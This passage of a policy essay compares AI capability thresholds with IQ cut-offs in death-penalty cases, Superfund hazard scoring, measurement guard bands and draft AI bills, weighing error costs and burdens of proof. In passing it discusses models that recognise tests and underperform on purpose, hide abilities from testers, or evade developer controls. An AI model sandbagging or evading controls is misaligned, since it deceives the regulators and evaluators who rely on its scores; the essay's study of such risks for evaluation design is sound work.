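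In a part of the dissent that only Thomas joined, Alito criticizes the appeals court's use of the 69, the bottom of the interval around the lowest of five scores. He argues that a value at the end of an interval is less plausible than one near the middle. He imagines a student who takes an IQ test every year at school and scores 90 or more ten times, in the 80s once and 71 once. A rule based on the bottom of the lowest interval would let that student's claim proceed. Sotomayor answers that the appeals court had since made clear that it did not use such a rule.

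Alito is right about the statistics, and his point also applies to AI tests. Suppose a model's true score is 75, the legal line is 80 and each test has a standard error of 2. The top of a single test's 95% interval will reach the line about 29% of the time. If testers run five independent tests and look only at the highest interval, it will reach the line about 83% of the time. Under this rule, more testing would increase doubt about whether the model is below the line, when it should reduce it.

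The justices also disagree about which scores to trust. Alito cites psychologists who consider higher scores more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness or lack of effort can lower a score while nothing is likely to raise it. This resembles the argument that an AI test score is roughly a lower bound on capability. Sotomayor cites another expert, who warns that people can also score above their true IQ. AI models can likewise score above their true ability, for example when the test questions were in their training data.

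Sotomayor also relies on the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argues that when several scores lie close together and far from 100, the true score may be even lower. The association attributes this to regression to the mean, but for a single low score that effect normally implies a true score closer to 100. The composite calculation better supports the association's conclusion, since Smith's composite is lower than the average of the five scores.

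Sotomayor and Alito cite the same chapter of an American Psychological Association handbook. Alito takes the composite and the median from it, while Sotomayor quotes its advice that clinicians may benefit from using clinical judgment to interpret the full set of scores and intervals. Kevin McGrew, one of the chapter's four authors, also co-wrote the AGI Score paper. The two publications are broadly compatible, but the chapter allows judgment about borderline results, which a strict cut-off on the AGI Score would not.

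### What the burden of proof does

Sotomayor and Alito agree that the prisoner must prove the disability, but they differ on how inconclusive scores affect that burden. For Alito, Smith had to show that his IQ was 70 or lower, not just that it "could be". An interval that includes 70 shows only that an IQ of 70 or below is possible, which is much weaker than showing that it is more likely than not.

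Sotomayor also does not treat the interval as proof. In her view, a range that reaches 70 lets the prisoner continue with the case, which he must then prove with the rest of the evidence. Smith persuaded the trial court, but that court said the result depended largely on which expert it believed. Alito warns that without clear rules these cases will become battles between experts.

Alito also objects that the lower courts lowered their estimate of Smith's IQ because of his difficulties in daily life, although *Moore* had barred courts from using personal facts to move an estimate within its range. Sotomayor answers that the trial court accepted the full ranges and used the other evidence to judge Smith's intellectual functioning as a whole. The drafters of any law with a similar second stage would therefore have to specify whether the additional evidence helps to estimate the score or can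 override it.

### Where the comparison with IQ fails

The main difference is in the consequences of a mistake. If a court wrongly decides that a prisoner's IQ is above 70, the state may execute someone whom the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court rejected Florida's rule in *Hall* because of that risk. If a regulator wrongly decides that a model is above a capability line, the developer loses money and the public loses a useful product, but the regulator can reverse the decision. The more dangerous error is probably the opposite one, in which a model above the line escapes the law. The reason for giving prisoners a wider inquiry therefore does not apply to developers.

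An AI capability score also means something different from an IQ. Psychologists interpret an IQ by comparing it with the results of a large population that took a standardised test. An AI model has no comparable population, and its score can change by tens of points when someone changes the software around it. "Adaptive functioning" has no obvious equivalent for AI models either. Clinicians have an established framework for assessing daily life, but regulators would have to create one, perhaps by looking at what customers do with a model or at security incidents.

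Some of Smith's evidence dated from school, before anyone could have expected a low score to help in court. Benchmark results that a developer published before a law existed might be trusted for the same reason, but any new model would have to be tested after the law was in place.

This kind of inquiry is also slow. Smith brought the claim after *Atkins* was decided in 2002, and the case did not end until 2026. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a similar inquiry for AI would have to be much faster, or the law would have to specify what the developer may do in the meantime.

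### A hazard score of 28.50

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to deal with hazardous waste sites in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores sites with its Hazard Ranking System and can add those that score 28.50 or higher to the National Priorities List, which makes them eligible for long-term clean-up paid for by the programme.

The system measures four routes, or pathways, by which pollution can reach people and the environment: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. EPA's *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* (2017) added pollution that enters buildings from the ground below. Each pathway gets up to 100 points, based on how likely a release is, what the waste is like and who or what it could harm. The formula in EPA's *The Hazard Ranking System* then takes the root mean square of the four pathway scores:

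site score = √((G² + W² + S² + A²)/4)

The letters stand for groundwater, surface water, soil and air. Squaring gives extra weight to the worst pathway. A site with only one dangerous pathway needs 57 points on it to reach 28.50, while a site with two needs about 40 on each. With a plain average, 57 points from one pathway would give a site score of only 14.25.

The root mean square is Fourati's generalised mean with p = 2, which is outside the range Fourati used. It has the opposite effect to Fourati's rule, because low scores elsewhere no longer hide one serious hazard. An AI system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 95 as a root mean square, compared with 38 under Fourati's rule. The root mean square may be better suited to a law meant to limit danger, since a model that lacks one ability can still do a lot of harm with the other nine.

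The formula also affects which errors matter. A site that scores 60 for groundwater and zero for everything else has a site score of 30. A 4-point error in the groundwater score could lower the site score to 28, just below the cut-off. Adding 4 points to one of the zero scores would raise the site score by less than 0.1.

Congress wanted at least 400 sites on the first list, so in 1982 the EPA chose a cut-off of 28.50 that would let enough of the roughly 700 sites it had scored qualify, according to the National Academies. CLU-IN's *CERCLA Background Handout*, a training document, gives the length of the first list as 406. Despite its two decimal places, the cut-off does not mark a scientific boundary between safe and dangerous sites, and it would presumably have been higher if Congress had asked for 300 sites.

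The EPA still uses the 28.50 cut-off, but it substantially revised the scoring system in 1990 and added a component in 2017, so the same facts might produce a different score today.

### Do courts accept rough scoring?

In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1985), several companies challenged the ranking system itself before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears these cases. The court held that the companies had missed the 90-day deadline and that the system was reasonable in any case. It relied on the system's narrow purpose, which was to identify quickly and cheaply the sites that might need further action, and on the EPA's awareness of the system's technical limits. Environmental Law Reporter's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1985) covers a companion ruling from the same day, in which the court described a listing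 as merely a statement that a site needs closer study.

In 1986 Congress passed a stricter law, quoted in the EPA's *Regulatory Context of the HRS*, that requires the Hazard Ranking System (HRS) to assess relative risk accurately "to the maximum extent feasible". The EPA maintains that listing a site is not a judgment of its owner and does not assign liability or require the owner to do anything.

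The companies then challenged the scores of individual sites. In the D.C. Circuit's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), one dispute concerned two aquifers. The EPA had found pollution mainly in the upper aquifer but counted the people who drank from the lower one, because boreholes connected the two. Eagle-Picher objected that no data showed polluted water moving through the boreholes. The court accepted the EPA's inference because the agency had documented the pollution and the boreholes, and the company had no evidence that the boreholes had sealed.

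The court also accepted borrowed data. The EPA first scored a mining site in Kansas with data from the Oklahoma side of the same mining area. It later gathered local data and lowered the score from 66.74 to 58.15, and the court upheld the listing. The 8.59-point correction made no difference because the score was still far above the 28.50 cut-off, but it would have put a site that first scored 35 below the cut-off.

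In a later case, a score nearer the cut-off helped the company. Environmental Law Reporter's *National Gypsum Co. v. EPA* (1992) describes how the EPA scored a Pennsylvania site as if it contained highly toxic boron compounds, without trying to find out which form of boron was in the groundwater. The court cancelled the listing because the scoring was arbitrary and a new calculation might put the site below the cut-off. The company did not have to prove that the correct score was too low for listing.

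The D.C. Circuit's *Genuine Parts Co. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2018) concerned another pair of aquifers, beneath Indianapolis. The EPA decided that they were connected and scored them as one, which gave the groundwater pathway the maximum of 100 and the site a score of 50. If the EPA had scored the aquifers separately, the site would not have qualified, so a single yes-or-no judgment changed the score by more than 21 points. Deciding whether saved notes count as memory could also change an AI model's score, though by less.

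Three diagrams in the EPA's own sources appeared to show a layer of clay and other sediment between the aquifers. The companies pointed this out, and the court cancelled the listing because the EPA never addressed the diagrams. The court accepted that the EPA might still find convincing evidence of a connection between the aquifers. Jaffe (2018), in *Just How Arbitrary Does EPA Have to Be*, comments that it is quite hard for the agency to lose such a case.

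The same ruling shows two ways for a scoring system to handle missing data. If the data do not establish that two aquifers are connected, the EPA's rules require it to score them separately, which favours the companies. But the EPA also lacked enough data to tell which way the groundwater was flowing, and it resolved that doubt against the companies. It included three groups of drinking-water wells within four miles, serving more than 96,000 people, although the companies argued that the polluted water flowed away from them. The court upheld this because the EPA had followed its established instructions, which weight wells by distance. Scoring rules can therefore resolve doubt differently for each item, provided that they are set beforehand. The AGI Score has no comparable rule for a marker who cannot tell whether a model has earned a point.

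The court accepted rough scoring when it upheld the system as a whole, because listing is a first step, but it is stricter about individual sites. It gives the EPA considerable leeway on technical questions, yet expects the agency to have evidence for a judgment that decides the result and to answer evidence on the other side. The court also recognises that a listing can damage a company's reputation and the value of its property, even though it creates no liability.

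### Where the comparison with Superfund fails

A court that tolerated a quick and inexpensive score for listing sites to investigate would have much less reason to tolerate one as a basis for the prison terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Superfund cases are better precedents for a law under which reaching the threshold only starts a review.

A borderline score decides less on its own in death penalty cases, where the consequence is severe, than in Superfund listing. If the interval around a single IQ score includes 70, a court has to consider more evidence before it can reject a claim of intellectual disability. A Superfund score of 28.50 makes a site eligible for listing without any interval, and closer investigation comes afterwards. Two areas of law are not enough to establish a general principle, and Alito's approach would let IQ scores alone decide more cases. Still,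 neither area offers much support for imposing a severe penalty based on one composite score whose interval includes the cut-off.

The two kinds of cut-off also have different purposes. The EPA chose 28.50 because it produced a list of the length the agency needed. A regulator with enough staff to review ten models a year could choose an AI threshold in the same way, and a small error would then only swap one borderline model for another. But if a threshold is supposed to mark human-level ability, an error may mean that a model is wrongly classified as having or lacking that ability.

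A waste site stays in place while officials investigate, although its pollution can spread. A developer, however, could publish a model's weights before a slow investigation ended, so the investigation would protect the public only if the law restricted release in the meantime.

Genuine Parts won because it could read the studies behind the score and find the diagrams that the EPA had overlooked. If a testing body kept its questions, answers and marks private, an AI developer would have little chance of finding a similar mistake, and a court would have little to review.

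## What should a legal trigger do when the score interval straddles the line?

Suppose the legal line is 80 and a model scores 78 with a standard error of 3, close to the total in the error budget above. The 95% interval, 72.1 to 83.9, includes the line. A law that worked like the Superfund cut-off would use only the score, so it would not cover the model, while one that followed the IQ cases would require further review. Legislators have other options, but most of them reduce either false positives or false negatives by increasing the other.

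### Four possible rules

The simplest rule compares the *point score*, the measured score without its interval, with the line. A second rule triggers the law only if the whole interval is above the line, and a third triggers it if any part of the interval reaches the line. The fourth treats the result as undecided if the interval straddles the line, and calls for more testing or a wider review.

The table compares the rules for two models with true scores of 78 and 82, each measured with a standard error of 3. The first model can only produce a false alarm, and the second can only produce a miss.

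| Rule | Score that triggers the law | False alarms (true score 78) | Misses (true score 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point score | 80 | 25% | 25% |
| Whole interval above the line | 85.9 | 0.4% | 90% |
| Any part of the interval reaches the line | 74.1 | 90% | 0.4% |
| More testing or review if the interval straddles | 85.9 | 0.4%, and 90% undecided | 0.4%, and 90% undecided |

The whole-interval rule would miss even a model with a true score of 85 about 61% of the time. It also rewards careless testing, because a model tested with a standard error of 6 would need to score 91.8 to trigger the law. Under the any-part rule, a score of 68.2 with the same standard error would trigger it, giving developers a reason to test precisely.

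The fourth rule produces few immediate errors because it postpones nearly all the hard decisions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies a similar rule to software that detects objects with a laser sensor. If the interval includes the limit, the result is "not determined", which doesn't establish whether the software is safe and can occur even when the limit has been exceeded. A law that uses this rule needs interim limits on the developer, and it needs one of the other rules to decide cases that are still unresolved after the last permitted test.

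### Guard bands

Inspectors faced this problem long before AI. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, which a joint committee of international measurement bodies wrote and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It defines a *guard band* as the interval between a legal limit and the reading at which an inspector acts.

The point-score rule has no guard band. The guide calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. A decision based on a reading very close to the limit can have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the two sides usually agree on how much uncertainty they will tolerate. In one rule for checking measuring instruments, two standard errors must be no more than a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. An AI law that used the point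 score could similarly reject any test whose standard error was too large.

A guard band can protect either side. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard error of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. In another example, a factory protects its customers by setting its acceptance limits for resistors slightly inside the permitted range. Of every 100 resistors made, 10 are faulty. Inspection catches 9 of these but also rejects 7 good ones.

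Sport uses guard bands that protect the accused. Since 2010 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) has published "decision limits" for certain drugs. It sets each limit by adding a guard band to the permitted threshold, so that a laboratory can be at least 95% confident that a sample over the limit is also over the threshold (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*, 2023). For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the decision limit is 1,200 (Smith, *Froome adverse analytical finding*).

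The cyclist Chris Froome gave a sample in 2017 with an adjusted reading of 1,428, which was over the decision limit but only started an inquiry. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* says that Froome showed a tribunal how a permitted dose could have produced the reading. The guard band allowed for laboratory error but not for differences in how the drug passes through people's bodies.

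A guard band can't correct a badly placed line either. Cycling Weekly's *WADA defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* reports that a scientist who helped establish the salbutamol rules admitted a "terrible blunder" in the research behind them. WADA maintained the threshold was correct.

EU food law has much wider guard bands. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies from January 2027, officials testing for pesticide residues subtract a standard uncertainty allowance from the reading, and the food fails only if the result is still over the limit. For most pesticides the allowance is 50% of the reading, so with a limit of 1 the reading has to be above 2. The laboratory must also confirm an excess with a second, independent analysis.

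Two features of this regulation would suit an AI law. The 50% comes from years of tests that compared laboratories across the EU, and each laboratory must show that its own uncertainty is no larger, so nobody can change the outcome by reporting a more convenient error bar. A similar comparison between AI testing bodies would reveal differences in harnesses and marking that one body's reruns can't. The regulation also lets officials use a smaller allowance if the residue could exceed the safe dose for short-term exposure, because missing a violation would then do more harm.

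### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the model's true score is above the line, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the law triggers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the decision is wrong whenever the model is really below the line. If the law doesn't trigger, the expected cost is p × M. Triggering is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

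p > F/(F + M)

In *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, Jiang and Yang (2026) derive the same rule for factories deciding whether a production process is good enough to approve.

The model that scored 78 is 2 points below the line, or two-thirds of a standard error. On a bell curve, that gives about a 25% probability that its true score is above 80. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the law should trigger at any probability above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so it triggers here. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability has to be above 50%, so the law doesn't trigger. The decision changes when a miss is about three times as bad as a false alarm.

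A statute doesn't need to mention probabilities, because each cost ratio corresponds to an *action point*, the measured score at which the law triggers. With a standard error of 3 and the line at 80, the action points are:

| Relative cost of the mistakes | Probability needed | Action point |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 39 times as much | 2.5% | 74.1 |
| A miss costs 9 times as much | 10% | 76.2 |
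| Equal costs | 50% | 80.0 |
| A false alarm costs 19 times as much | 95% | 84.9 |
| A false alarm costs 39 times as much | 97.5% | 85.9 |
| A false alarm costs 999 times as much | 99.9% | 89.3 |

Three of these action points match rules from the first table. The any-part rule makes sense if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm, the whole-interval rule if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss, and the point-score rule if the two errors are equally bad. A legislature that wrote "the 95% confidence interval" into a trigger would adopt one of the 39-to-1 ratios, probably without having discussed it.

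The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the law does in response, so one line can have several action points. If the law wrongly requires extra safeguards, the developer pays for some computing and users lose some legitimate answers. A mistaken ban takes away the developer's product, and a mistaken conviction may send someone to prison. A law could reasonably require safeguards from a score of 76.2, impose a ban from 80 and allow prosecution only from 89.3, the score that meets the standard in the speeding example. These figures are only illustrations, but a single action point for all three consequences would be hard to defend.

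False alarms also do harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that if evaluations are too strict, people could lose trust in them and take a later warning about a real danger less seriously.

### What the calculation assumes

The 25% figure comes from treating every true score as equally plausible before the test, but a regulator often knows more. Suppose closely related models suggest a score of about 74, with a standard deviation of 4. Combining this with the measured 78 lowers the probability of being above the line to about 8%, and the law no longer triggers at nine to one. If the related models suggest 82 instead, the probability rises to about 41%. A statute should say whether testers may use such evidence. Otherwise, two testers could reach opposite decisions from the same score.

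The formula also gives every miss the same penalty, whether the true score is 80.1 or 95. That is artificial, because a model at 80.1 is hardly more dangerous than one at 79.9, which the law deliberately exempts. If the penalties for misses and false alarms both grew in proportion to the distance from the line, a score of 78 would trigger the law once the penalty per point was about 5.4 times as large for a miss as for a false alarm, compared with 3 times under fixed penalties. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that more complex penalties are possible, but keep fixed ones because they are easier to interpret and apply.

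The most doubtful assumption is that errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. OIML's guide assumes that the tester has already corrected every significant known bias. Weak elicitation is a known bias, but nobody knows its size for a particular model. If it lowers the score by between 0 and 5 points, with every amount equally likely, the probability that the model is above 80 rises from 25% to about 56%. The law would then trigger even if a false trigger were as bad as a missed one. In that case, the action point falls from 80 to 77.5. If a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false one, the action point falls from 76.2 to about 73.2.

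If nobody corrects the bias, a more precise test can make misses more common, because it shrinks the guard band that happened to offset part of the bias. Suppose a model's true score is 82, but its testers understate it by 5 points, so it scores 77 on average. With a standard error of 3, the nine-to-one action point is 76.2 and the model triggers the law about 61% of the time. If the testers add questions and cut the standard error to 1, the action point rises to 78.7 and the model triggers the law about 4% of the time.

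Food laboratories correct this kind of error before they apply a margin. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023), which covers mould toxins, a laboratory can measure its "recovery", the share of a known amount of toxin that its method detects. If the method detects only 80% of what is there, the laboratory adjusts the reading upwards before subtracting the uncertainty. AI testers could try something similar by training a model to hide a known ability and measuring how much of it their usual methods bring out. The correction would be rough, because a model trained to hide an ability may not behave like one that is merely hard to test.

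If the statute defines the true score as performance with a fixed amount of effort, no correction is needed.

### Testing again

More testing in response to an uncertain score can make the result less reliable if the parties choose when to stop. A model with a true score of 82 will score below 80 on about one test in four. If the developer can take three tests with independent errors and submit the lowest score, the chance that at least one is below 80 is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. With ten tests, it is about 94%.

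The same three tests give very different results depending on how the law combines them. This table uses a line of 80 and no guard band:

| Score that counts | Misses (true score 82) | False alarms (true score 78) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three | 58% | 2% |
| Highest of three | 2% | 58% |
| Middle of three | 16% | 16% |
| Average of three | 12% | 12% |

The average is the best general choice if the errors follow a bell curve. The median is slightly less precise, but a single broken test affects it less.

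Appeals can have the same effect as picking the lowest score. Suppose a developer whose model scores 80 or more may ask for one retest, and the new score replaces the old one. A model with a true score of 82 would avoid the trigger about 44% of the time, compared with 25% for a single test. Averaging the two scores would remove most of this advantage. The law would also have to require testers to register each official test before running it, or a developer could secretly discard unwelcome results.

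EU food law handles retesting well in its check for ergot, a fungus that grows on cereals. Officials take two subsamples at the start and examine one. If it contains no more than half the legal maximum of ergot, the grain passes. Otherwise they examine the second, and the grain passes or fails on the average of the two. Officials therefore have no discretion over whether to retest, and they cannot discard the first reading.

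An AI law could copy this design. A first score below 74.1 would clear the model, and a score above 85.9 would trigger the law. A score in between would lead to a second complete test, and the average of the two scores would decide. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.1 instead of 3. If a miss is treated as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the law would apply from an average of 77.3. Compared with applying the same ratio to a single test, this design would reduce the chance of missing a model whose true score is 82 from about 2.6% to 1.6%, and the chance of a false alarm for a model whose true score is 78 from about 73% to 62%.

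These gains depend on the second test being independent of the first. Averaging three tests with new questions but the same harness and marker would reduce the total standard error in the budget above only from 2.9 points to 2.6, while changing the questions, harness and marker each time would reduce it to about 1.7. Shared errors would also make the three results tend to agree, leaving less to gain from picking the lowest score. The 58% is therefore close to a worst case.

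Retesting also costs money, and the cost formula limits how much it is worth. For a score of 78 and a nine-to-one cost ratio, the best immediate decision is to trigger, which will be a false alarm about 75% of the time. Even a perfect second test could therefore save, on average, no more than 75% of the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm means only a few weeks of extra safeguards, accepting them may be cheaper than repeating an expensive evaluation.

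A wider review can look at different evidence instead of estimating the same score again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of such evidence depends on how differently safe and dangerous models behave in the test. In one of Kaur's examples, an attempt to bring out harmful behaviour succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is not.

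If those rates applied to models above and below the line, a success would raise the 25% probability to about 75%, and a failure would lower it to about 4%. Either result would settle the case at nine to one. If the attempt succeeded 90% of the time with both kinds of model, the result would not change the probability.

Few tests will sharply separate models near the line, because a model that scores 79 can do almost everything that a model that scores 81 can. A review is more useful if it directly examines the danger that led to the law, such as a model's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack. But as Kaur notes, a model may recognise tests and underperform on purpose, and many tests that all fail for this reason give a regulator much less evidence than their number suggests.

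A law with several thresholds has a similar problem. If it had a separate line for each of ten domains, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a model below all ten lines would trigger the law about 40% of the time. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* recommends dividing the permitted error by the number of results that an argument relies on. Here that means 0.5% per domain, which keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5% but makes each test more likely to miss a model above its line.

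All of these choices have to be made before the first test. Gekker and colleagues say that experts should agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, not debate them once it is under way. The same applies to the number of tests and how their results are combined.

### Does a margin only move the line?

An action point of 76.2 is itself a new bright line. The trigger applies to a model that scores 76.3 but not to one that scores 76.1, although the tests aren't precise enough to distinguish them. Any rule with a yes-or-no outcome has this problem.

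But a guard band, unlike a lower line, shrinks as the evidence improves. If better testing cut the standard error from 3 to 1.5, the nine-to-one action point would rise from 76.2 to 78.1. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows the same pattern in factory decisions. With small samples, approval under rules that include a margin requires a process well above the standard, but as the samples grow, the requirement converges on the standard under all of these rules. If the line were instead lowered to 76.2, a model with a true score of 78 would trigger the law almost every time, however precise the test became.

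The margin also changes few decisions. In Jiang and Yang's simulations, allowing for uncertainty mainly affected processes close to the threshold. It could substantially reduce expected losses when approving a bad process caused a larger loss than rejecting a good one.

The objection is stronger if the line already includes a safety margin. Suppose experts think that serious danger starts at 85, and legislators choose 80 to be safe. An action point of 76.2 would then partly double-count that caution. Legislators should therefore say whether 80 is the level they are worried about or an early warning of it. If it is an early warning, they have less reason to treat a miss at 81 as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

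### What if nobody knows the costs?

Nobody can confidently calculate the harm from missing a dangerous model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, say the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate. They want such estimates to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not to be the sole basis of a strict rule. Weighing harms against benefits also involves value judgments, which they think regulators are the most legitimate people to make.

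A developer and a regulator would estimate the costs of a false trigger and a missed one very differently once they had seen a model's score, which is a good reason not to recalculate those costs for each model. But using the point score isn't neutral, since it is right only if the two mistakes are equally costly. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) likewise treats fixed thresholds and guard bands as implicit approximations to a rule based on costs.

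Legislators often need only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a standard error of 3, the action point is 77.1 if a miss is 5 times as bad and 75.0 if it is 20 times as bad, so a fourfold disagreement about the ratio moves the action point by only about 2 points. For the model that scored 78, legislators need to decide only whether a miss is more than three times as bad, which is much easier than putting a figure on the harm from either mistake.

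Regulators in other fields already choose numbers for comparable trade-offs. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats it as unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. These are limits on risk rather than cost ratios, but regulators had to make the same kind of judgment about how much safety is worth to set them.

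The formula is least useful when people think a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the action point would be about 68.8, nearly four standard errors below the line. The bell curve is unreliable that far out, and if a model with that score were truly above 80, an undetected elicitation failure would be a likelier reason than bad luck in the test. A legislature that accepted this ratio should require safeguards well below the line regardless of the error bars, and use direct evidence about the danger to decide when a developer may remove them.

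## Who should bear the uncertainty?

Suppose a model scores 78 against a legal threshold of 80, with a standard error of 3. Someone must prove which side of the threshold the model is on, someone must pay for a retest, and someone must bear the risk of a mistake until the new result arrives. A law can assign these burdens to different parties. For example, it could require the developer to pay for the retest and the state to prove its case, while the public bears the risk from the model in the meantime.

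The burden of proof matters most when the law also demands a high level of confidence. The table assumes a standard error of 3 and compares a law that requires the developer to prove its model is below 80 with one that requires the state to prove the model is above 80. The figures assume that every true score is equally plausible before testing, and they don't account for weak elicitation. American courts don't attach percentages to standards of proof, so the confidence levels correspond only loosely to any real standard.

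| Confidence required | Law applies from, if the developer must prove "below" | Law applies from, if the state must prove "above" | Range that the burden alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (more likely than not) | 80.0 | 80.0 | None |
| 75% | 78.0 | 82.0 | 4 points |
| 95% | 75.1 | 84.9 | About 10 points |
| 99% | 73.0 | 87.0 | 14 points |

If the law requires only that a claim be more likely than not, a developer with a score of 78 wins no matter who has the burden of proof, because there is only about a 25% chance that the model is above the line. If the law requires 95% confidence, whoever has the burden loses every case with a score between 75.1 and 84.9.

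### Why the developer?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, while regulators are short of expertise and information. The paper uses these assumptions to decide how detailed AI rules should be, but they also support putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has the model, the training records and the engineers who know which harness suits the model, so it can usually reduce the error more easily than a government tester can.

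Placing the burden on the state also lets the developer benefit from imprecise tests, as the whole-interval rule does. Placing it on the developer gives the developer a reason to pay for more questions and a second marker, but not for better elicitation, which would mostly raise the score. Someone else has to do the elicitation, or at least check it.

KatjaGrace (2026) asserts in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it, but does not estimate the difference. On that view, missing a model that is over the threshold is vastly worse than flagging one that is under it, so the developer should bear nearly all the uncertainty.

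Some people would go further and require a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that a model won't cause serious harm. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company has to convince outside auditors before it deploys a model, and has to halt development while they remain unconvinced. Westover wants AI development to slow down but opposes this method. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgments that lack a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. Westover also notes the opposite risk, that the system might stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

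Under a composite trigger, a developer would only have to show that its model scores below 80 on a specified test, which doesn't require a theory of what makes a model safe. Westover's objection applies again if the law also covers what a model could score after easy modification. The developer would then have to prove that nobody outside the company could easily modify the model to reach 80, and no amount of testing can fully prove that.

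Westover prefers limits that don't require judging a particular model, such as a ban on using any AI model less than six months old for AI research. A model's age can be measured with almost no error, but a rule based on age applies equally to strong and weak models.

### Why the state?

A mistaken trigger can take a useful product away from people who rely on it, and the state normally has to justify doing that. A dispute also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness cost about $26,000. At that price, testing ten domains with three harnesses each would cost about $780,000, excluding salaries. That is 0.16% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 16% for one with $5 million.

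David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a similar concern about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. He objected that its threshold of 10^25 training operations would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the draft also contains a $500 million revenue test. A revenue test can spare small firms the expense of testing, but a firm's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Public funding for testing would protect small firms without exempting them.

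Regulators also have an interest in the result, because an agency gains authority when more models cross the threshold. It may therefore come to prefer test harnesses and scorers that produce high scores. Westover warns that vague standards would let regulators or auditors favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic's draft puts most of the burden on the state. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the main test would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

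The Commerce Department would have to prove this in a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would need a detailed case separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm to the public of not blocking the model.

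A composite score would carry little weight in such a hearing. Even a score of 95 with a tiny standard error measures only what a model can do, and the department would still have to show that serious harm was imminent. That is a lot to prove for an order that, by Rijo's account, would last 45 days.

Safety advocates argued that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to change it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law.

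### Amodei's November proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the government more latitude in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). He proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of progress. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

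*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a proposal that would let the government block both the release of a model and its training or use inside the company if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary and secret decisions. An unacceptable risk sounds easier to prove than an imminent one, but the word "unacceptable" leaves open how likely the harm must be and who has to show it, and those details would decide most borderline cases.

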